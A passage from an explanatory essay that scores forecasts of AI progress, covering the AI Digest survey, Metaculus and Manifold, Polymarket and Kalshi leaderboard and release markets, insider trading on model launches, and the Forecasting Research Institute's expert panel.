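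Metaculus users had been forecasting a narrower event since 2021, in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. In early 2025, its 284 forecasters had a median estimate of 2026, while Manifold traders put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 above 80%. Those forecasts are compatible, since the leading companies keep their best models private. The July results didn't settle the Metaculus question, which stayed open with an estimate of August 2026.

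The strangest outcome was on Polymarket. Under the contract's opening terms, it would pay if any AI won a gold medal at the Olympiad by the end of 2025, but its resolution depended on two prizes, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize. The Grand Challenge requires developers to make their AI open-source before the first day of the contest, and traders described the other prize as a contest for open models on easier problems. Neither OpenAI nor Google had entered its model for these prizes or released it. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, the contract had 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Around the end of the year, "Yes" was selling for 0.1 cents.

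Someone at OpenAI who knew the score and bought "Yes" there on July 17 would have lost nearly the whole stake by December. Yudkowsky had noticed this danger in 2021, when he learned that the Grand Challenge's open-source rule could stop a correct prediction from counting. He called the rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and reworded his forecast to avoid it. Polymarket has since offered a contract for 2026, and the description in Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* again begins by saying that the contract will pay if any AI gets a gold medal.

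## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

The Olympiad tested forecasters on a single outcome. A survey about 2025 offers a broader test, because one crowd answered eleven questions over the same seven weeks. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran the survey with AI Futures Project. That group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then advances very quickly.

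### Who answered, and when

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its mailing list. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong general record, shared their answers publicly, so some of their followers may have taken the survey too.

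According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. The respondents were not superforecasters, and most were not established domain experts, so their results are weak evidence about either group.

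OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, partway through the survey. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. The survey's aggregate forecast pools both groups by taking the median of each person's median forecast.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Baseline | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
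| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

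### Two near-perfect benchmark forecasts

Respondents correctly expected rapid progress on all five benchmarks. Two of their median forecasts were almost exactly right, though both were partly lucky.

On FrontierMath, people who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median forecast below 24%, a score o3 reached before 2025 began. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The survey's overall median of 40% combines the two groups. If the survey had opened three weeks later, its median would probably have been near 50%.

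The later group may also have started from too high a baseline. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's figures, and o3 never scored above about 19% in Epoch AI's tests.

RE-Bench, built by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI open-ended engineering problems, such as making code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the original seven tasks. The forecast of 1.1 was close to this result but may have been too low, because newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if METR had tested them.

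The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was off by 20 points. The organisers had told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since these might suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Others thought the benchmark looked hard and didn't extrapolate from the trend in past scores.

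SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the crowd's forecast was too high. Respondents argued that companies tune their models for it and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. These arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI still finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%, because the models it ran had together solved 87% of the problems. The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated scores, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

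The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the starting and final scores come from somewhat different tests. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each number, and roughly a third to two-fifths of those answering a question did. About 86% of the intervals contained the result on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, compared with 77% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The average over all seven numeric questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%. But all the intervals for a question, such as the 111 valid ones for revenue, were predictions of the same number, so this tests the forecasts on only seven outcomes.

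### Why the revenue forecast was so low

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was the sum of OpenAI's figure for August 2024 ($3.6 billion), a projection of $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI. OpenAI was growing fast, so its August figure was much too low by December. Epoch AI later estimated about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2024, or $6.4 billion together.

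The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline. If respondents had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, they would have arrived at

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $22 billion.

On that assumption, the old baseline accounts for about $6 billion of the $14.4 billion miss. The rest comes from underestimating revenue growth, which was about 4.8-fold in the year.

Some people may have misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which would be lower than annualised revenue. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly meant the full year. Cotra misread the question, and her forecast of $17 billion was very close to the companies' actual total for the year. But she believes she had multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth factor, in which case the misreading didn't affect her forecast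 (Planned Obsolescence).

Prieto found that forecasters in the Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark results and slightly overestimated economic indicators. In the AI Digest survey, the largest underestimate was of an economic indicator, a single revenue figure for three companies. That isn't enough to overturn the earlier pattern, but it is evidence against a general rule that people who follow AI exaggerate its commercial success.

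Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and forecasters expected the share naming computers or technology to more than quadruple. It rose from about 0.45% to 0.625%, though the exact figures depend on which months one averages. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply picked a small round number.

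### Ratings that OpenAI could redefine

Four questions were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Under its 2023 rules, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Would OpenAI report a higher risk level? | Median probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
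| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Void |

OpenAI replaced the rules in April 2025, and the new version left out persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question on chemical and biological weapons too, because OpenAI tracked that risk differently under the new rules, but they eventually resolved it "Yes".

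That decision greatly affects the score. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but 0.14 if the question is excluded. Respondents were still wrong on the substance. Like the biology experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, they doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

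### What a place on the leaderboard is worth

Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth. Three AI Futures Project staff agreed to have their names shown. The organization reports that Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th of the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement, which is a fairer comparison than his overall rank. Vollmer ranked 8th of the 275 who answered later.

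Cotra's place is also impressive because she registered her forecasts a week before o3 and still finished ahead of nearly everyone who had seen it. She placed high because she was less wrong than most others, even though she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and forecast little more than half of the actual revenue.

Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and oversaw how the questions were resolved, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, although his colleagues were on it. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the worst forecasters fell much further behind the middle than the best got ahead. Under this kind of scoring, avoiding a terrible answer improves a forecaster's rank more than being exactly right on one question.

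Ten questions resolved, which is very few for ranking 413 people. Suppose that skill accounts for 5% of the variation in people's scores on any one question and luck for the other 95%. Over ten independent questions, the share of the variation due to skill rises to

(10 × 0.05) / (1 + 9 × 0.05) = 34%.

If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the best guess for the true rank of the person in third place is about 29th, with an 80% chance that it lies between 3rd and about 137th. There would be only about a 63% chance that the person in third place is more skilled than the person in fourteenth. The ranking would be more reliable if skill played a larger role, but it is less reliable because the questions weren't independent. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers on one question tended to give high answers on most of the others.

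The three AI Futures Project staff provide somewhat better evidence as a group. If rankings were pure luck, three people chosen in advance would all land in the top 10% about one time in a thousand. But colleagues who discuss AI every day may hold nearly the same views, and if their forecasts had been identical, the chance would be one in ten. Staff who did badly could also have stayed anonymous. All three did particularly well on Cybench and public concern, and each did worst on a question where they expected too much progress (SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer, RE-Bench for the other two).

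The leaderboard is a good reason to take these forecasters seriously, but it offers almost no basis for preferring one over another. It is also weak evidence about their longer-range views, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

### The same questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Romeo Dean, one of the survey's organisers, moderated versions of its questions on Metaculus. The table compares the community predictions on February 22, 2025 with the survey medians. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

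| Question | Metaculus forecast (forecasters) | Metaculus error | Survey error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.25 (12) | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 89.3% (12) | +8.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 70.3% (8) | −11.7 points | −20.0 points |
| OSWorld | 70.8% (10) | −1.8 points | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 65.7% (15) | +25.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion (8) | −$14.1 billion | −$14.4 billion |

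Each crowd was closer on three of the six questions. Metaculus' forecasters had at least another month of news, and all of them could take o3 into account. Compared with only the survey respondents who answered after o3, Metaculus would do relatively better on FrontierMath, but its error would still be larger, at 25 points versus about 10 for those respondents. The two crowds' errors on revenue are nearly the same, probably in part because the Metaculus question carried over the survey's outdated baseline.

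The two crowds also gave similar chances of a higher rating for chemical and biological risk, 25% on Metaculus and 30% in the survey. On cybersecurity, Metaculus forecasters gave 85% and survey respondents 60%, and the answer was "Yes". By February, however, OpenAI had already raised its rating for autonomy, and Metaculus had resolved that question. This strongly suggested which way the other ratings would go, and survey respondents didn't have that information.

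Market prices from those weeks are even scarcer, and no Polymarket contract seems to match any of the survey's questions. On FrontierMath, Manifold's 14 traders thought a score above 65% was less likely than Metaculus' forecasters did. The score was 40.7%, so Manifold was closer. One small market on one benchmark is far too little evidence to judge which of the markets, Metaculus and the survey forecast 2025 best.

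### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, and it closed on January 25. The questions are about the state of AI on December 31, so there are no official results yet to compare with the survey's medians. Other people's forecasts on some of the same measures can already be checked against most of the year.

One measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Length is METR's estimate of how long the task would take a skilled person. In mid-January the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

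Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR may therefore be unable to measure time horizons accurately by the end of the year.

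Manifold's traders also changed their forecasts. The survey's question is how many months the horizon takes to double, based on a line fitted through a year of record-setting models. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, one trader bet heavily at 7% against a doubling time under three months, shortly before the survey closed. By early March the price of that outcome had risen to 18%, and the market's median was about 3.9 months. Starting from Opus 4.5, that pace would bring the horizon to roughly 40 hours within a year. This is higher than Cotra's forecast of 24 hours, but unlike her, the traders had seen Opus 4.6.

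Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, has been closer to what Cotra expected. She forecast that the index would rise from 154 to 169 by December. Prices in March on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172. By the middle of the year the index stood at 161 and was growing by 15 points a year, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI Futures Project review. At that rate it would end the year near Cotra's forecast and slightly below the Manifold median.

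Scores on individual benchmarks have risen faster. Cotra expected a score of about 80% on the original FrontierMath problems by the end of the year. In June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* already saw a 99% chance of a score of at least 80%, and they were just as sure about a harder set of problems that Epoch AI had added in 2025.

Cotra's median forecast for revenue was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. If growth matches 2025's, her median will again be too low, this time because of an arithmetic error.

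Forecasts of public concern may prove too high for a second year. Cotra expected the Gallup figure to rise from 1% in December 2025 to 2% a year later. *AI 2027* had also predicted a rise, and by mid-2026 its authors called this their biggest predictive error because the poll had shown no increase.

Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of August 13. Of the five easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, where several systems had perfect scores. It could probably also make a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday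 party.

Of the five harder tasks, the only one AI had arguably done was writing a publishable mathematics paper. Cotra judged AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by December, and the count in August was consistent with that. She relied heavily on two AI models to help score the tasks, several of which have no clear test.

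Whether AI progress in 2026 has been faster than expected depends on whose expectations one uses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic, since by the project's own estimate progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. These groups answered different questions at different times, so their ranking is weaker evidence than whether each group predicted too much or too little progress.

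## Real-money markets on AI companies and model releases

AI Digest's survey asked mostly about what AI systems would be able to do. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet mostly on which company will top a public leaderboard at the end of a month, when a company will release a particular model, and how much AI companies will be worth. Polymarket's contract on Google having the best model at the end of 2025 had 12,396 traders and about $6 million in volume, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*. By comparison, the Metaculus versions of the survey's numeric questions had between 8 and 15 forecasters each.

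### How Arena ranks models

In these contracts, "best" means first on Arena, the website formerly called LMArena or Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By March 2026 users had cast more than 5.6 million votes on over 330 models, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). Arena turns these votes into scores on the Elo scale, which also ranks chess players. Leaving ties aside, the share of users who should prefer model A to model B is

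1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)),

where A and B are the models' scores. On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,539 and another Google model, Argon, was second with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). With a gap of 11 points, users would choose Carbon over Argon 51.6% of the time. It would take about 4,000 direct votes between the two to distinguish that from an even split at two standard errors. A contract worth millions of dollars can therefore depend on a difference that most users would never notice.

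Users tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. Arena's default setting, "style control", adjusts the scores for this, but most of the contracts use the unadjusted scores. That probably explains why Google won the August 2025 contracts even though, as the Georgetown research centre CSET noted, OpenAI's new GPT-5 had taken first place on the leaderboard. The rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* required style control to be off. Raab (2025) describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5 after noticing that other people were misreading a ranking site.

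Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena anonymously. The blogger Willison quotes a paper which found that a few companies had tested several versions privately and could withdraw the scores they disliked. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good that version is. If ten equally good versions had scores with a random error of 5 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high on average, until later votes corrected it. An error of that size could easily decide a monthly market when the leading scores are close.

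### Prices and winners since late 2024

In November 2024, Kalshi opened its contract on the best model of 2025, and traders broadly agreed that OpenAI would win, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*. But on January 3, 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google an 83% chance of leading at the end of that month and OpenAI a 13% chance, according to Mousterou (2025).

OpenAI's price for the end of the year then slid. For about two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, traders gave Elon Musk's company xAI a 35% chance of winning, more than OpenAI or Google. Google's price rose slowly until November, then jumped above 91% after the company released Gemini 3, and its contract paid out in December. OpenAI, the early favourite, had lost, but Kubinec gives no opening price, so the early forecast can't be scored.

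On Polymarket, Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic won from February to September 2026, and Google won again in October. The table gives the favourite's price on several dates and the Brier score of that one contract.

| Date of price | Contract ends | Favourite | Winner | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | December 31, 2025 | Google, 91% | Google | 0.01 |
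| Late December 2025 | March 31, 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| Late December 2025 | June 30, 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| March 24, 2026 | March 31, 2026 | Anthropic, 97% | Anthropic | 0.001 |
| March 24, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic | 0.19 |
| March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Anthropic, 48% | Not yet known | – |

The two bad scores reflect one mistake, because both came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 taking first place in February. The prices are also only those that journalists happened to report. On March 24, the June prices of the four leading companies added up to 116%. Scaling them down to total 100% lowers Anthropic's price from 57% to 49% and worsens its score from 0.19 to 0.26.

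In every row, the favourite was the company already in first place, so a rule that always predicts no change would have picked the same names. DeFi Rate's list of 15 monthly winners shows how often that rule was right over different lengths of time. The company that won one month also won the next month 12 times out of 14, three months later 8 times out of 12, six months later 2 times out of 9, and nine months later 1 time out of 6. These counts overlap and include only two changes of leader, so they are not reliable frequencies. Still, traders were right to be less sure about later dates, and 65% at six months may have been too confident.

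The favourite for December 2026 has changed along with the leaderboard. Early in the year, Octagon AI listed Google's Gemini at 48% and ChatGPT at 14%. By March 24, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic 48%, Google 26%, OpenAI 14% and xAI 11%. In late July, Google's price on Polymarket's version of the market was 12%, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Google then won the October market, and by November 24 traders gave it a 97% chance of winning the November one.

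If Google also finishes the year in first place, its March price will score 0.55 and its July price 0.77, so the forecast will have got worse as the date approached. But the July price reflected very little trading, about $1,400 on Google's contract and $194 on OpenAI's. Contracts for companies that Polymarket had not yet named stood at 50% with no trades.

### How wording and volume matter

In October 2026 traders exchanged about $4.2 million on this question on Polymarket and $97,000 on Kalshi. Google won on Polymarket, while every model that Kalshi listed resolved "No". The results differed because Polymarket's monthly contracts are on companies, while Kalshi's are on particular models and don't cover every model that could finish first. Similarly, in July and September Anthropic won on Polymarket but no listed model won on Kalshi, so someone who correctly expected Anthropic to lead could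 have bought a Claude contract on Kalshi and lost.

This also means that adding up Kalshi's prices for the Claude models does not give Anthropic's chances. Kalshi's year-end contract is an exception because it pays out on the company, according to the rules in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. For December, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a model that takes the lead in between could give the two exchanges different winners.

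Large trading volumes make these markets look more informative than they are. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* breaks down the $4.7 million traded on Polymarket's October 2025 market. About $1.1 million was on Microsoft, which never had much of a chance, and only $417,000 was on Google, which won. Some traders were probably buying "No" on Microsoft at 99 cents or more to collect a small, nearly certain return. Such trades add volume but provide almost no information about who will win. DeFi Rate also counts Kalshi's contracts at face value, so a contract bought for one cent adds a dollar to the total.

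Even by these generous measures, trading has fallen. Polymarket's monthly total fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to less than an eighth of that in October 2026. Kalshi's was $3.2 million in February 2026. Asterisk found that markets with more volume were more accurate, but only among those lasting 90 days or more. If that holds for AI, thin trading reduces accuracy most in long-running contracts like the one for the end of 2026, for which Polymarket Explorer at one point showed 89 traders and $10,000.

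### Release dates and company values

Polymarket often lists the same event with several deadlines. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set a deadline ladder, and use it to separate what traders know about whether an event will happen from what they know about when. The price for the last deadline, π, covers the "whether". For the "when", they compare the earlier prices with a baseline that gives the event the same chance of happening on each remaining day:

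F = 1 − (1 − π)^(d/D)

Here F is the baseline probability for an earlier deadline, d is the number of days until that deadline, and D is the number of days until the last deadline. If the actual price is close to F, it adds little information about timing.

PredictMarketCap lists prices for three AI models on March 24, 2026 that allow the same calculation.

| Release | Price, later deadline | Price, earlier deadline | Same chance every day |
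|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% by June 30 | 58% by April 30 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 39.5% by June 30 | 26% by May 31 | 29% |
| Claude 5 | 21.5% by April 30 | 3.6% by March 31 | 4.5% |

The later price alone was enough to estimate the earlier one to within about three points. Traders had a view on whether each model was coming soon, but apparently almost no information about which month it would come out. GPT-5.5 came out before the end of April (Miller, *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5*, 2026), so its April price scored 0.18.

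Three ladders on one day are a small sample, but the result matches a much larger study of geopolitical conflicts. Across 282 ladders, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in Polymarket's prices was about timing. One day before the first news report, prices were at 50% or higher for 56% of the unscheduled events that later happened. They were that high for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates are known in advance. AI companies rarely announce release dates far ahead, so model launches are probably more like the conflicts.

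Traders can predict releases better once hints appear. In August 2025, after press leaks and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, they gave GPT-5 a 75% chance of release by August 10, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. OpenAI released it by that date. Prices move a lot when the possible release is further away. The chance traders gave GPT-6 of being released by June 30, 2026 fell from 49% in late December to 21% three months later.

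Contracts on company values mostly track the news. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the contract on a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. By June, traders could bet on a valuation of $4 trillion by the end of the year, and Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 9* shows that they gave it about a 10% chance. Traders probably considered the $500 billion target easy to reach by then.

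Other company contracts have done worse. OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company after traders had given that only a 24% chance. In late December 2025, traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by the end of 2026 and OpenAI a 29% chance. Kubinec took this as a sign of irrational prices, since hardly any company could afford either one. By March the price for OpenAI had fallen to 12%. Prices like these can stay too high for months because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for little return.

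### Trading on inside knowledge

Many employees may know a model's release date before the public does. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, four Polymarket accounts that had bet on a release by December 13 made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported. Kubinec doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk a job there for a few thousand dollars. Larger bets have also aroused suspicion. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 on it, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The WIRED report behind that story counted 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, according to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of information leaks, includes several OpenAI launches among its examples.

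None of these trades proves that anyone had inside information. People who search for new accounts with big wins will find some that were just lucky, and nobody investigates the new accounts that lost. OpenAI's dismissal of an employee is stronger evidence of insider trading. The company told staff in early 2026 that the person had used confidential information on prediction markets, though it didn't describe the trades.

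In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The case involved Google's list of most-searched people, not AI models. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (OPB, 2026) adds that most traders had given the eventual winner almost no chance, which is when inside knowledge is most profitable.

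The case for allowing insider trading is that it moves the price towards the truth. Exchanges have courted insiders for this reason, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But insiders make more money if the price moves late. In 2023 Manifold users bet on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May. Several traders who knew about the statement agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply. The price was still 59% shortly before the statement came out.

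Insiders also drive other traders away. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, one trader in five knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. Out of 100 traders, 60 will buy "Yes" if the true answer is yes (20 insiders and 40 others), and 40 will buy it if the answer is no. Someone who offers "Yes" for sale and finds a buyer should therefore raise the chance of "Yes" to

60 / (60 + 40) = 60%.

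Selling for less than 60 cents loses money on average, and for the same reason nobody should offer more than 40 cents to buy. An outsider whose careful research puts the chance at 55% can't expect to profit at either price, so the research never affects the market price. The 20-cent gap would also make Polymarket fall back on displaying the last traded price. If one trader in fifty were an insider, the gap would be only 2 cents.

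Insider trading could therefore improve prices in the last days before a launch but worsen them in the months before, when careful outsiders would otherwise have the most to contribute. No study seems to have tested this on AI contracts. In the geopolitical markets, Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from timing. But those accounts' trades didn't help predict events in the next few days any better than the current price alone, so copying them would not have given outsiders earlier warning.

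Under Kalshi's rules for its year-end contract, employees of the organisation that supplies the result may not trade. Google and Anthropic instead run internal markets where staff bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. This lets the companies use their employees' knowledge without anyone profiting from outsiders.

### No accuracy score for AI contracts

No published study seems to measure how accurate Polymarket or Kalshi is on AI questions alone. Asterisk's analysis of the two exchanges covered some AI contracts but didn't score them separately. The analysis expressed doubt that these contracts could help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, partly because AI experts don't regard Arena's votes as a credible measure of quality.

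Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on the two exchanges to study calibration by subject, but technology launches fall into a leftover category without its own result. Le's method is to fit the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). When a is near zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For Kalshi trades more than a month before closing, b was 1.73 in politics and 0.96 in entertainment. Google's 74% price for March 2026 would become 86% with the politics figure and 73% with the entertainment figure, taking a as zero. Without a figure for AI, nobody knows which correction to make, or whether to make one.

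Polymarket has reported an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution. It counts any price on the right side of 50% as correct, and Fan and colleagues point out that high accuracy is easy to achieve this way when most contracts resolve "No". The leaderboard contracts are an extreme case. They covered 12 companies in October 2025, so answering "No" for all of them would have been 92% accurate without identifying the winner.

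No panel of superforecasters or AI specialists seems to have published forecasts on the same leaderboard or release-date contracts either. Karvetski's comparison of superforecasters with Polymarket was about interest rates, and AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores and revenue. A panel could easily answer the monthly question on the same day and under the same rules as the traders, but a useful comparison would take a long time because the leader rarely changes. A panel that in December 2025 gave Anthropic the best chance for March would have beaten the market by a wide margin, but on one of only two changes of leader in 15 months.

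## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its first outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since June 2025, and plans to continue for at least three years. All three groups answer the same dated questions in the same weeks. Nobody has arranged a similar comparison for the contracts on company leaderboards.

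### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists (many of whom study technology), employees of AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. This group is closer to what most people mean by AI experts than the specialists in the 2022 tournament were. The superforecasters come from Good Judgment's list.

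Most of the people the institute wanted did not join. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on its list, 57 took part. The institute reweights the answers so that the experts resemble the original lists on characteristics such as field, which barely changes its main results. But reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between those who joined and those who didn't. If the people who expect the fastest progress are too busy building AI to answer surveys, the panel's median will be too low.

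The institute bases part of participants' pay on their accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

Some questions have no outside measure, so the panel's later opinion decides them. For example, panelists forecast which of three scenarios the average panelist would choose in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the launch post presented those forecasts, because predicting what other people will say is different from estimating the probability that something will happen. The institute revised the post. Questions about time horizons, mathematical proofs and leaderboard scores mostly avoid this problem.

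In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that when they disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. On two later questions, superforecasters expected more progress than experts. The table gives each group's median forecast. The first two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of April and May 2026. The last row is from results published in February 2026, as quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

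| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year AI beats the superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Superforecasters may have changed their minds faster than experts. The institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

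### Software tasks at 80% success

Cotra and Manifold's traders forecast METR's time horizon at 50% success. The panel forecast the 80% version, which is much shorter for the same AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

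P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. P is 0.8 when (t/h)ᵇ is 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. Cotra's 50% horizon of 24 hours and the experts' 80% horizon of 3.4 hours could describe the same system if b were about 0.7.

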